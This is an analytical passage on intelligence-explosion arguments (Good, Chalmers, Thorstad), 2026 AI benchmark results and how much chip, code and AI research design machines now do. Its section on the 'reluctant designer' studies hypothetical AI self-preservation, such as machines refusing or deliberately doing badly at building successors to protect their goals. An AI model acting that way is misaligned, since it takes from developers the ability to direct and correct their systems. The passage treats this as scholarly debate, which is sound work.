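In the AI Podcast Clips interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet said that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. He defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a later post he called it a conversion ratio with an upper limit, and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder instead of a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement makes little difference. Towell, who quotes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence is unlike height but thinks the rest is mostly wrong. The comparison also omits the most important fact here, how close humans are to the limit. If they are still far from it, machines have plenty of room to improve on them.

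In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that big gaps in cognitive ability tend to go with big gaps in the power to shape the environment, and compared people with chimpanzees. Our tools and culture exist because human brains could make them, and a chimpanzee surrounded by the same tools would not get far. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that brains matter little, but it is weaker evidence that a brain somewhat better than ours would make a large difference. Chollet could fairly answer that a human raised without any culture would not get far either.

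Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took another approach in "Universal Intelligence" (2007), where they defined intelligence as a single number. They started from the idea that an intelligent agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote the score of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Adding ten bits to the program cuts an environment's weight to about a thousandth.

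The definition shows that a single scale is possible, but the scale isn't useful for deciding what counts as superhuman. Nobody can compute K in general, so researchers can only approximate the score, and the weights depend on the programming language they use to measure length. Two agents can also reach the same total with very different strengths, so one with a superhuman total might be worse than people at designing chips. Legg and Hutter's scale has a ceiling, as Chollet thinks it should. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that would need unlimited computing power.

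The forecast does not depend on any of this. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, set the threshold at an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". Even if Szabo is right about specialisation, we can still worry about, or hope for, a machine that specialises in designing machines. Chollet's point about the environment is a stronger objection. If good design depends on laboratories, factories and other people, even a brilliant designer has to wait for them.

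### How current systems compare with people

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, and those in Tier 4, the hardest group, are at research level. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, according to the company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

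This is a percentage of problems solved, not a comparison with people. The problems come from different specialities, so probably no mathematician could solve nearly all of them, and Astra very likely has more breadth than any one mathematician. It may still have less depth than the specialist who wrote a given problem. A correct final answer also doesn't show that Astra could have proved it, and somebody else had already chosen the question and knew that it had an answer.

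Open problems are better evidence of superhuman ability, since nobody already knows the answers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving some long-standing ones, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks. This is the company's account of its own product. A model that solves such a problem has done something people had not managed, although some problems stay open partly because few people work on them.

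*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a quite different test, a collection of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The games use no words or numbers and rely on as little outside knowledge as possible.

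On each level, an AI scores (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the AI takes. The score is capped slightly above the human standard. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. The human baseline for each level comes only from the people who finished it, so the test compares AI with successful players, not with the average person. Somebody who got stuck on several games would score well below 100 per cent.

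When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Astra's result depends heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

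The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. TNW also corrected its own published comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol had played on the Standard harness, and OpenAI had already raised Sol's score to 38.3 per cent by keeping its reasoning and compressing old context.

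Chollet, whose response appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for the test. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human players could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average, so people do not play these games perfectly.

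His remark about tools also holds up well. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several formats. When the model received the grid as raw numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to write code it needed 6, compared with about 10 for people. The same model went from failing to superhuman when its input and tools changed, though Banwait ran each version only once. He concludes that perception is the main difficulty. The ARC Prize Foundation had concluded that it was not, because models given the right strategy could play some of the games in the ordinary format.

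But a model can also make its own tools. When it could run code, Astra wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added one for combat and another to predict where the guards would walk. ARC Prize notes that the human players had no such help. If we are our tools, a machine that builds its own tools as it goes is not limited to the environment it started in, at least when that environment is software.

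It is much less certain how far skill at these games carries over to anything else. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July 2026, nearly four times Sol's official record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with its result on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on puzzles of the same type, though his test could not establish what Anthropic had used. The same doubt applies to any model built after March 2026, including Astra.

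Newer figures need care for a similar reason. Banwait's comparison lists several systems close to 100 per cent, but their developers reported these scores themselves, on the public games. The ARC Prize Foundation rejects public scores as a measure of general intelligence, and it released a program that gets 100 per cent by replaying human moves to show why. Banwait's own system, which uses a freely available model on a single graphics processor, scored 16.53 on hidden games, compared with 1.21 for the first winner in the same competition.

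Astra is also expensive. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers were paid roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most work.

Long computer tasks are closer to ordinary work. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark contains 108 complete workflows that take humans a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). The AI operates real software through the screen, often moving between applications and working with realistic files. Earlier tests used mostly short, narrow tasks, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Graders record both full and partial completion. The difference matters because an agent can get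 nine steps out of ten right and still send the wrong invoice.

On the benchmark, AI agents lost track of constraints and of information from earlier steps, missed changes that were not visible on the screen and failed to check their own work. Office workers make these mistakes too, but an AI that makes them often is not yet superhuman at office work. The benchmark appeared in June 2026, before Astra, which OpenAI now claims is the best computer-use model in the world. But being better than other models doesn't mean that Astra beats a competent person over an hour and a half of work.

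### Which thresholds have machines met?

| Threshold | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better than people at one task | Met many times over, from arithmetic and Go to most levels of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Better than any one person across a field | Probably met for mathematics problems with checkable answers; not shown for long computer tasks |
| Weak superhumanity, or speed superintelligence | Not shown; the speed exists, but not the full range of human ability |
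| Collective superintelligence | Not shown; companies can run many copies, but would have to outdo whole human organisations |
| Strong superhumanity, or quality superintelligence | Not shown in general; arguable in narrow fields such as chess |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Not met |
| Designs better computers faster than people | Not tested by any of these benchmarks |

Current systems do not fit very well into either of Vinge's categories, a human mind running faster or a mind qualitatively better than ours. Astra is faster than people, better than nearly all of them at hard mathematics, and possibly worse than a careful assistant at several hours of paperwork. More speed would not fix such a weakness, and neither would more copies if they all tend to lose track of the same things.

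Szabo's picture of machines as lopsided specialists explains only part of this. He expected a separate machine for each job, but one general-purpose model does research mathematics, learns unfamiliar games and operates a desktop computer. His point about simulation has lasted better, since the strongest results are in mathematics and games, where a computer can check each attempt quickly and exactly. The ARC Prize Foundation similarly observed in its paper that AI can automate a field when the model knows enough about it and gets exact feedback on whether it is right.

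Parts of computer design meet both conditions. Engineers can simulate a circuit before building it, and they can run a program to see whether a change made it faster. Other parts do not, such as deciding which kind of chip will be worth having in five years. A machine could therefore become superhuman at much of the design work Markoff describes while falling far short of Good's definition.

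## Why would such a machine design a better one?

Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.

The third statement follows from the first two and covers most of what Markoff's definition requires of the machine as a designer. But Good drew a larger conclusion, that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, but declined to guess what principles they would use. An explosion needs a long line of machines, each able to design one better than itself, and the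 three statements compare the machine only with people.

The philosopher David Chalmers explains how the first step in that sequence could work. The machine can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. People designed the machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself.

Good's argument works if "designs better" means that the machine can reach designs that people never could. But a designer can also be better merely by reaching the same designs sooner, as Vinge's weak superhumanity would, or more cheaply, or with fewer mistakes. Even if the first machine designs something better than itself, Good's argument doesn't establish how much better. Each later machine might improve on its designer by less, until the improvements hardly matter.

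### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers tried to fill this gap by distinguishing three levels. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. The equivalence premise: before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
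2. The extension premise: if there is AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. The amplification premise: if there is AI+, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

He concluded that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" means within decades.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war that destroyed the chip factories would be a defeater, and so would a decision by everyone concerned not to build the next machine. If a machine isn't clever enough to design a better one, that would be a reason to reject the amplification premise, not a defeater, because the machine has no such capacity to use. Chalmers kept the definition narrow on purpose. If a defeater were anything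 that prevents superintelligence, his conclusion would be true almost by definition.

For the equivalence premise, Chalmers relied mainly on the idea that the brain is a machine and that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. In his 2012 reply to critics, he gave this second argument a smaller role. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and we would not notice, because intelligent observers exist only where it succeeded.

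Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to improve it so that it produces more intelligent children. Beyond a certain point, improving a brain simulation makes it a more faithful copy of the same brain, not a more intelligent one, although engineers could run the copy faster or experiment on it. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible, since people can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a selection procedure. Today's language models are built with machine learning, so they meet this condition.

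The argument requires an extendible method only for the step from AI to AI+. After that, Chalmers expected more intelligent systems to find new methods. The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can produce a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than any its designer could produce.

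Chalmers also gave a version that does not need a single scale of intelligence. It needs only some ability that systems can have more or less of, such as skill at programming. Let G(x) be how much of the ability a system x has, and let G′(x) be the most that x can give to a system it creates. The ability is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

- We can create a system with more of the ability than we have, so G′(us) > G(us).
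- Among the systems that descend from us, each with more of the ability than its creator, G′ rises at least in proportion to G. If G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Together these conditions close the gap in Good's argument. Under the first, a designer can make something better than itself, and under the second, its creations can do the same again and again. If people score 100 for design ability and can build a machine that scores 110, the machine's score is 1.1 times theirs. By the second condition, it can then build a machine that scores at least 1.1 times 110, which is 121.

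Markoff's forecast about technology of all kinds also depends on other abilities improving along with programming ability. Programming ability might grow enormously without much improvement in medicine or in the ability to make peace. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle. He thought enough abilities would improve together to make the result interesting, but he considered it an open question how many would.

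### Ten per cent a generation

The proportionality thesis matters because a series of improvements can continue forever without getting very far. The table shows three lines of machines, each starting with a machine 10 per cent better than a human designer who scores 100. In one line, the gain stays at 10 per cent. In another, it halves with every generation (10, 5, 2.5 and so on). In the last, it is 10 per cent divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on).

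| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time | Gain is 10% divided by the generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 116 | 116 |
| 4 | 146 | 120 | 122 |
| 8 | 214 | 121 | 130 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121 | 156 |

With a steady gain, the score passes double the human level at the eighth generation and a hundred times the human level at the forty-ninth. If each gain is half the previous one, every machine is still better than the one before, but the total improvement levels off near 21 per cent. Machines can therefore keep designing better machines without causing an intelligence explosion.

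The series in the last column matches the halving series for two generations and then exceeds it, and mathematically it has no upper limit. But it takes more than 600 generations to double the human score and about 60 billion billion to multiply it by a hundred. Unlimited growth is therefore not enough to produce superintelligence on any useful timescale, even if each generation takes only a day.

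The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's series of increases in intelligence reaches a limit if each increase is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude this case, because a later system counts as the next step only if it exceeds its creator by at least δ, the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its own creator. This keeps the argument valid, but whether any machine can take a step that large still depends on the proportionality thesis.

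Chalmers's argument also depends on how intelligence is scaled. He conceded that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. The scores in the table are therefore meaningful only if we would recognise a machine scoring 200 as far more able than one scoring 100. Chalmers suggested using measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence, which is reasonable but rather vague for an argument about percentages.

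At a talk in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suspected that the proportionality thesis fails for teaching, since a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and the human brain has a limited capacity to learn. A machine that designs machines has an advantage because it can change the brain as well as the lessons. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish that an explosion would happen.

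### Thorstad's case against proportionality

Chalmers supported the thesis mainly with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average human's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designed nothing of importance. A 10 per cent increase in ability might therefore lead to an increase of well over 10 per cent in the next generation.

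The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this is a single observation from a very favourable time, the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He compared research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, but the remaining ones are deeper and warier, so they are harder to catch even for a cleverer angler. He granted that the thesis held at some points in the history of AI, but an explosion needs it to hold through many rounds of improvement.

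World population shows that a period of rapid growth can be a poor guide to later growth. It grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off, at around 11 billion by 2100 according to the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites.

Thorstad also accused Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability do not rise together as the thesis requires. Chalmers can avoid this problem by referring only to design ability, as his second version allows, but then the example fails because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. They are therefore not evidence that a better designer creates a better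 designer. It is also odd to call the difference between Turing and an average person small when the evidence for its size is that Turing designed a computer.

These criticisms of the example seem right to me in substance, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

 

Chalmers admitted in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument for AI++, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had focused on the thesis.

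Thorstad argues that such fast and sustained growth would be extraordinary, so its advocates need to provide strong evidence. He does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible, and he has not shown that the thesis is false. Chalmers needs slightly less evidence, because his argument does not require proportionality to hold forever. He suggested that it might hold only for a certain class of systems and for a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred. With steady gains of 10 per cent, 49 generations would be enough for a hundredfold increase, though that is still a lot to infer from Turing.

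A better reply drops the assumption of proportionality and considers the total amount of design work. Suppose that each 10 per cent gain takes twice as much work as the one before. A single designer would soon slow down. But if every generation of machines can do more than twice as much work as the last, because there are more copies or they run faster, the gains do not slow down. Harder problems alone therefore do not rule out an explosion. It depends on whether the supply of design work grows faster than the difficulty, which nobody can settle by analysing the concept of intelligence.

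Chalmers made a related point about speed by imagining a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a being would be far beyond us even if its individual thoughts were no better than a genius's. However, extra speed and extra copies would not help if machines were about to reach a ceiling on design ability. Good considered this possibility in 1962 and thought it unlikely. If there were a ceiling, he thought, the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred human geniuses, who might then find a way to remove it.

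### The reluctant designer

A machine that can design a better one might still decline to do so. Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better design. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. It would then have no successor, provided that it regarded the larger machine as itself.

Chalmers classed this reluctance as a motivational defeater, the kind he thought most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might design AI+ systems to be disinclined to create successors, or the systems might be intelligent enough to see that successors were not in their interests.

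Many writers on AI have expected such a machine to try to improve itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-improvement among the instrumental goals that many agents would share, which are goals useful for achieving almost any other goal. Whether a machine's goal is to cure malaria or make paper clips, it will do better if it is more capable. But the same list includes preserving one's goals and preserving oneself, which can conflict with self-improvement. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates the conflict with a brain implant that would raise your IQ but also make you want to kill your loved ones. Most people would refuse it, even if they wanted to be smarter.

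A machine that cares only about its goal has less reason to refuse to design a better one than Good's selfish machine does. If its goal is to make paper clips and it could be sure that its successor would make more, it should accept being scrapped, whereas a machine that values its own existence might still refuse. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent can safely change itself only if it foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals. Otherwise, a machine with the goal of designing a faster chip might rewrite that goal so that any chip counts as a success.

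That result assumes an agent that always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops this assumption and finds that an imperfect optimiser can drift exponentially from its original goals as it modifies itself. Incomplete knowledge does not have this effect. Real machines will make mistakes, so a careful one would have some reason to hesitate before changing itself.

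Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, turned this hesitation into a general argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. The usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are that it may have different goals and that almost any goal gives it reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Salib argued that these reasons apply equally to an AI considering building a more capable one. He added that the argument does not require phenomenal consciousness, because the AI only has to act as if it had these fears.

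Copying the goal may not solve the problem. In one of Salib's examples, an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. It builds a more capable AI with the same goal, so the new machine gets credit only for its own clips. The two machines then compete for the same steel, and the new one will probably win.

The economist Gans made an earlier version of this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, as a firm gets more done by employing specialists. To get more resources, a paper-clip AI would have to switch on an AI devoted to accumulating power. Salib did not want to rely on that assumption and argued that the danger remains when a machine rewrites its own code.

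On the Alignment Forum, petersalib pointed out that a modified machine may no longer share the original's goals, and would then not want to change back. If he is right, Good's remedy fails. Becoming larger might be safer than rewriting code, since it need not alter the goals directly, but Good noted that a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", as companies and countries can become too large to organise. He thought other explanations for the limits of human brains were more acceptable.

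Salib's forecast depends on the order in which machines acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of doing so, and ensuring that an improved machine keeps their goals. A machine that can improve itself but can't see the danger will go ahead. One that sees the danger but can't prevent it will stop, and one that can prevent it will go ahead safely. Salib thought that roughly human-level intelligence was enough to see the danger but probably not to prevent it. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time near the human level, at least if the decision were left to the machines.

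A machine's reluctance may not stop people from building a better one. A company does not need its current model's consent to train the next one. If it asks the model to help and the model refuses or does the work badly, the company can use a more willing model instead. Reluctance is a serious obstacle only if the machines control their own development or people cannot do without them.

Even then, competition could overcome it. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might ban AI+ because of the danger. They agreed that it would not, since a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power developed AI+ first. Machines could face the same problem, each building a successor because it expects its rivals to. Salib thought they would handle this better than people do, and cited work in game theory suggesting that AIs can cooperate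 more easily.

Such cooperation would have to include every machine able to build a successor. Chalmers considered the possibility that a single AI+ could start an explosion if it greatly valued creating more intelligent systems. Other AI+ systems might be able to stop it, unless it was the first and no other machine had reached its level.

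## How much of the design of computers and AI do machines do now?

We can also test Vinge's prediction against his sketch of a world without a Singularity, in which computer hardware stops improving early in the twenty-first century because people cannot automate its design. He thought this could happen if single neurons were far more powerful than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a human brain. He wrote that people would probably see this world as a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress.

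Processor clock speeds did stall at about that time. They had risen for decades, but hardly rose after about 2004. Smaller transistors no longer used proportionately less power, so a chip with a much faster clock would have overheated. Manufacturers instead gave each chip several processors and kept adding transistors. Hardware trends therefore don't show whether design automation has succeeded, since they can stall for physical reasons, and companies can keep hardware improving by hiring more engineers. To apply Vinge's test, we need to know whether people or machines do the design work.

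The design of computers and AI includes designing chips, writing the software that runs on them, and doing the research behind new AI models. Machines now do much of the detailed work in all three areas but make far fewer of the decisions.

### Designing chips

Intel's engineers drew the layout of the 4004, a 1971 processor with about 2,300 transistors, by hand. Nobody could do that for a current processor, which may have tens of billions. Engineers instead use a hardware description language such as Verilog, which looks much like program code, to describe what each part of the circuit should do. One program translates the description into logic gates, another places the gates on the silicon, and another connects them with wires. Other programs check that signals arrive in time and that the layout obeys the factory's rules.

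Vinge gave an earlier tool of this kind, computer-aided design, as an example of software that already spared people most low-level drudgery. He thought that a smaller and smaller elite was doing the truly productive work.

If we count transistors, machines were doing almost all of the layout of new chips long before language models existed. But people first decided what the chip was for, how many processors and how much memory it should have, and how fast it had to run, and left the remaining problems to the programs.

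Google tried to automate floorplanning, one of the harder problems in chip design, in which engineers decide where to put a chip's large components, mostly blocks of memory. Experts could spend months on it. "A graph placement methodology for fast chip design", published in *Nature* in 2021 by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, describes a system that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A neural network placed one block at a time on a grid, and an ordinary algorithm then arranged the small cells around the blocks. The reward was higher when the estimated wiring was shorter and less crowded. After training on other designs, the network produced floorplans in under six hours that the team judged as good as or better than those of human experts. Google used some of them in its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips on which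 it trains and runs its AI models.

Other chip designers disputed the comparison. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older techniques often did better. One was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a design and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse. Igor Markov, a researcher at the design-software company Synopsys, published further criticisms. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not tested the same method, because it had skipped the practice stage and given the network much less computing power. They also pointed out that Markov's employer sells competing software. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

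Google manufactured the chips, so the floorplans were good enough to build. That doesn't show they were better than the ones experts would have made with the best commercial tools. Outsiders cannot repeat that comparison on Google's chips because the designs are secret.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on program code, including Verilog. People give it a program to improve and an automatic test that scores each version. Language models suggest changes, the system runs the test, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. In one case AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and the company planned to include the change in a future chip. The improvement was small, and AlphaEvolve's developers acknowledged that the usual design software had found the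 same saving at a later stage.

Language models have also designed small processors. For *Chip-Chat* (2023), Jason Blocklove and colleagues had an engineer design a simple 8-bit processor in conversation with GPT-4. The model wrote the Verilog, while the engineer broke the job into steps and pointed out errors. The team then sent the design for manufacture.

In 2026, the start-up Verkor reported a much more independent agent, Design Conductor. Verkor says the agent turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a basic processor in 12 hours, without human help. The agent tested its design in simulation, but nobody could build the chip as designed, because the layout was for a model of a manufacturing process that universities use for research and no factory offers. The processor used RISC-V, an open standard with many published designs, so the training data for the underlying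 language models probably included plenty of similar work.

Verkor's result comes closest to a machine designing a computer, but the processor its agent designed was basic and far less advanced than the chips used to train the agent's own models.

### Writing the software

Programmers have relied on machines to write code for even longer than chip designers have relied on them for layout. Compilers translate source code into instructions that a processor can run, and they have written nearly all of these instructions for decades. Recent claims about automated coding concern the source code, which programmers used to type themselves.

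The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. The figure is the share of lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Some of the rest came from other programs, not people. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

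The share of lines doesn't reliably show who made the design decisions. An engineer might describe a feature in three sentences and receive a thousand lines of code, or spend a day explaining exactly how one function should work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

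Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its previous rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes did not save it four years of an engineer's time.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same optimisation test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. It can rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

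Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was and does not describe real training, where the company has not cut its costs by that much. The test is useful for comparing models with one another, and with people, on the same task. By that measure, Claude is far better than a skilled researcher at optimising code when someone else has set the goal and the checks.

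Gains on real systems can be much smaller. AlphaEvolve made one important piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models an average of 23 per cent faster, which reduced total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models had generated the changes, so they helped to speed up the training of their successors slightly.

Machines now do some of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code before the company accepts it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Claude also judges whether coding sessions succeed. In May 2026 it rated 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended problems as successful, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. But a Claude judge may make some of the same mistakes as the Claude whose work it is judging.

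### Research inside the companies

In research, somebody also has to decide which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. Anthropic introduced a measure of how much of this work Claude does in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The measure, called the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. The upper levels are:

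- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5, full autonomy:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Led" here refers to AL4, and it is a rather generous word, because at that level a person still chooses the task and supervises the result.

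Anthropic calculated the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise since February is probably too large to be only measurement error, but the exact figure is less reliable.

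OpenAI used a different standard. In "Research acceleration", also published in September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI made this judgement from its own measurements. The company's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, and it claims to be "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

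The two companies' figures cannot be compared, because Anthropic estimated how much of its work Claude leads, while OpenAI described what its system can do. Their announcements can also be hard to check. In July OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this contribution. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology complained more generally that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

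### An outside look at Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, has examined Anthropic's evidence twice. In May 2026 it reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models (METR, 2026). METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its earlier research, which found that people are bad at answering such questions.

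The later examination had much better access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers interviewed staff and studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that percentage.

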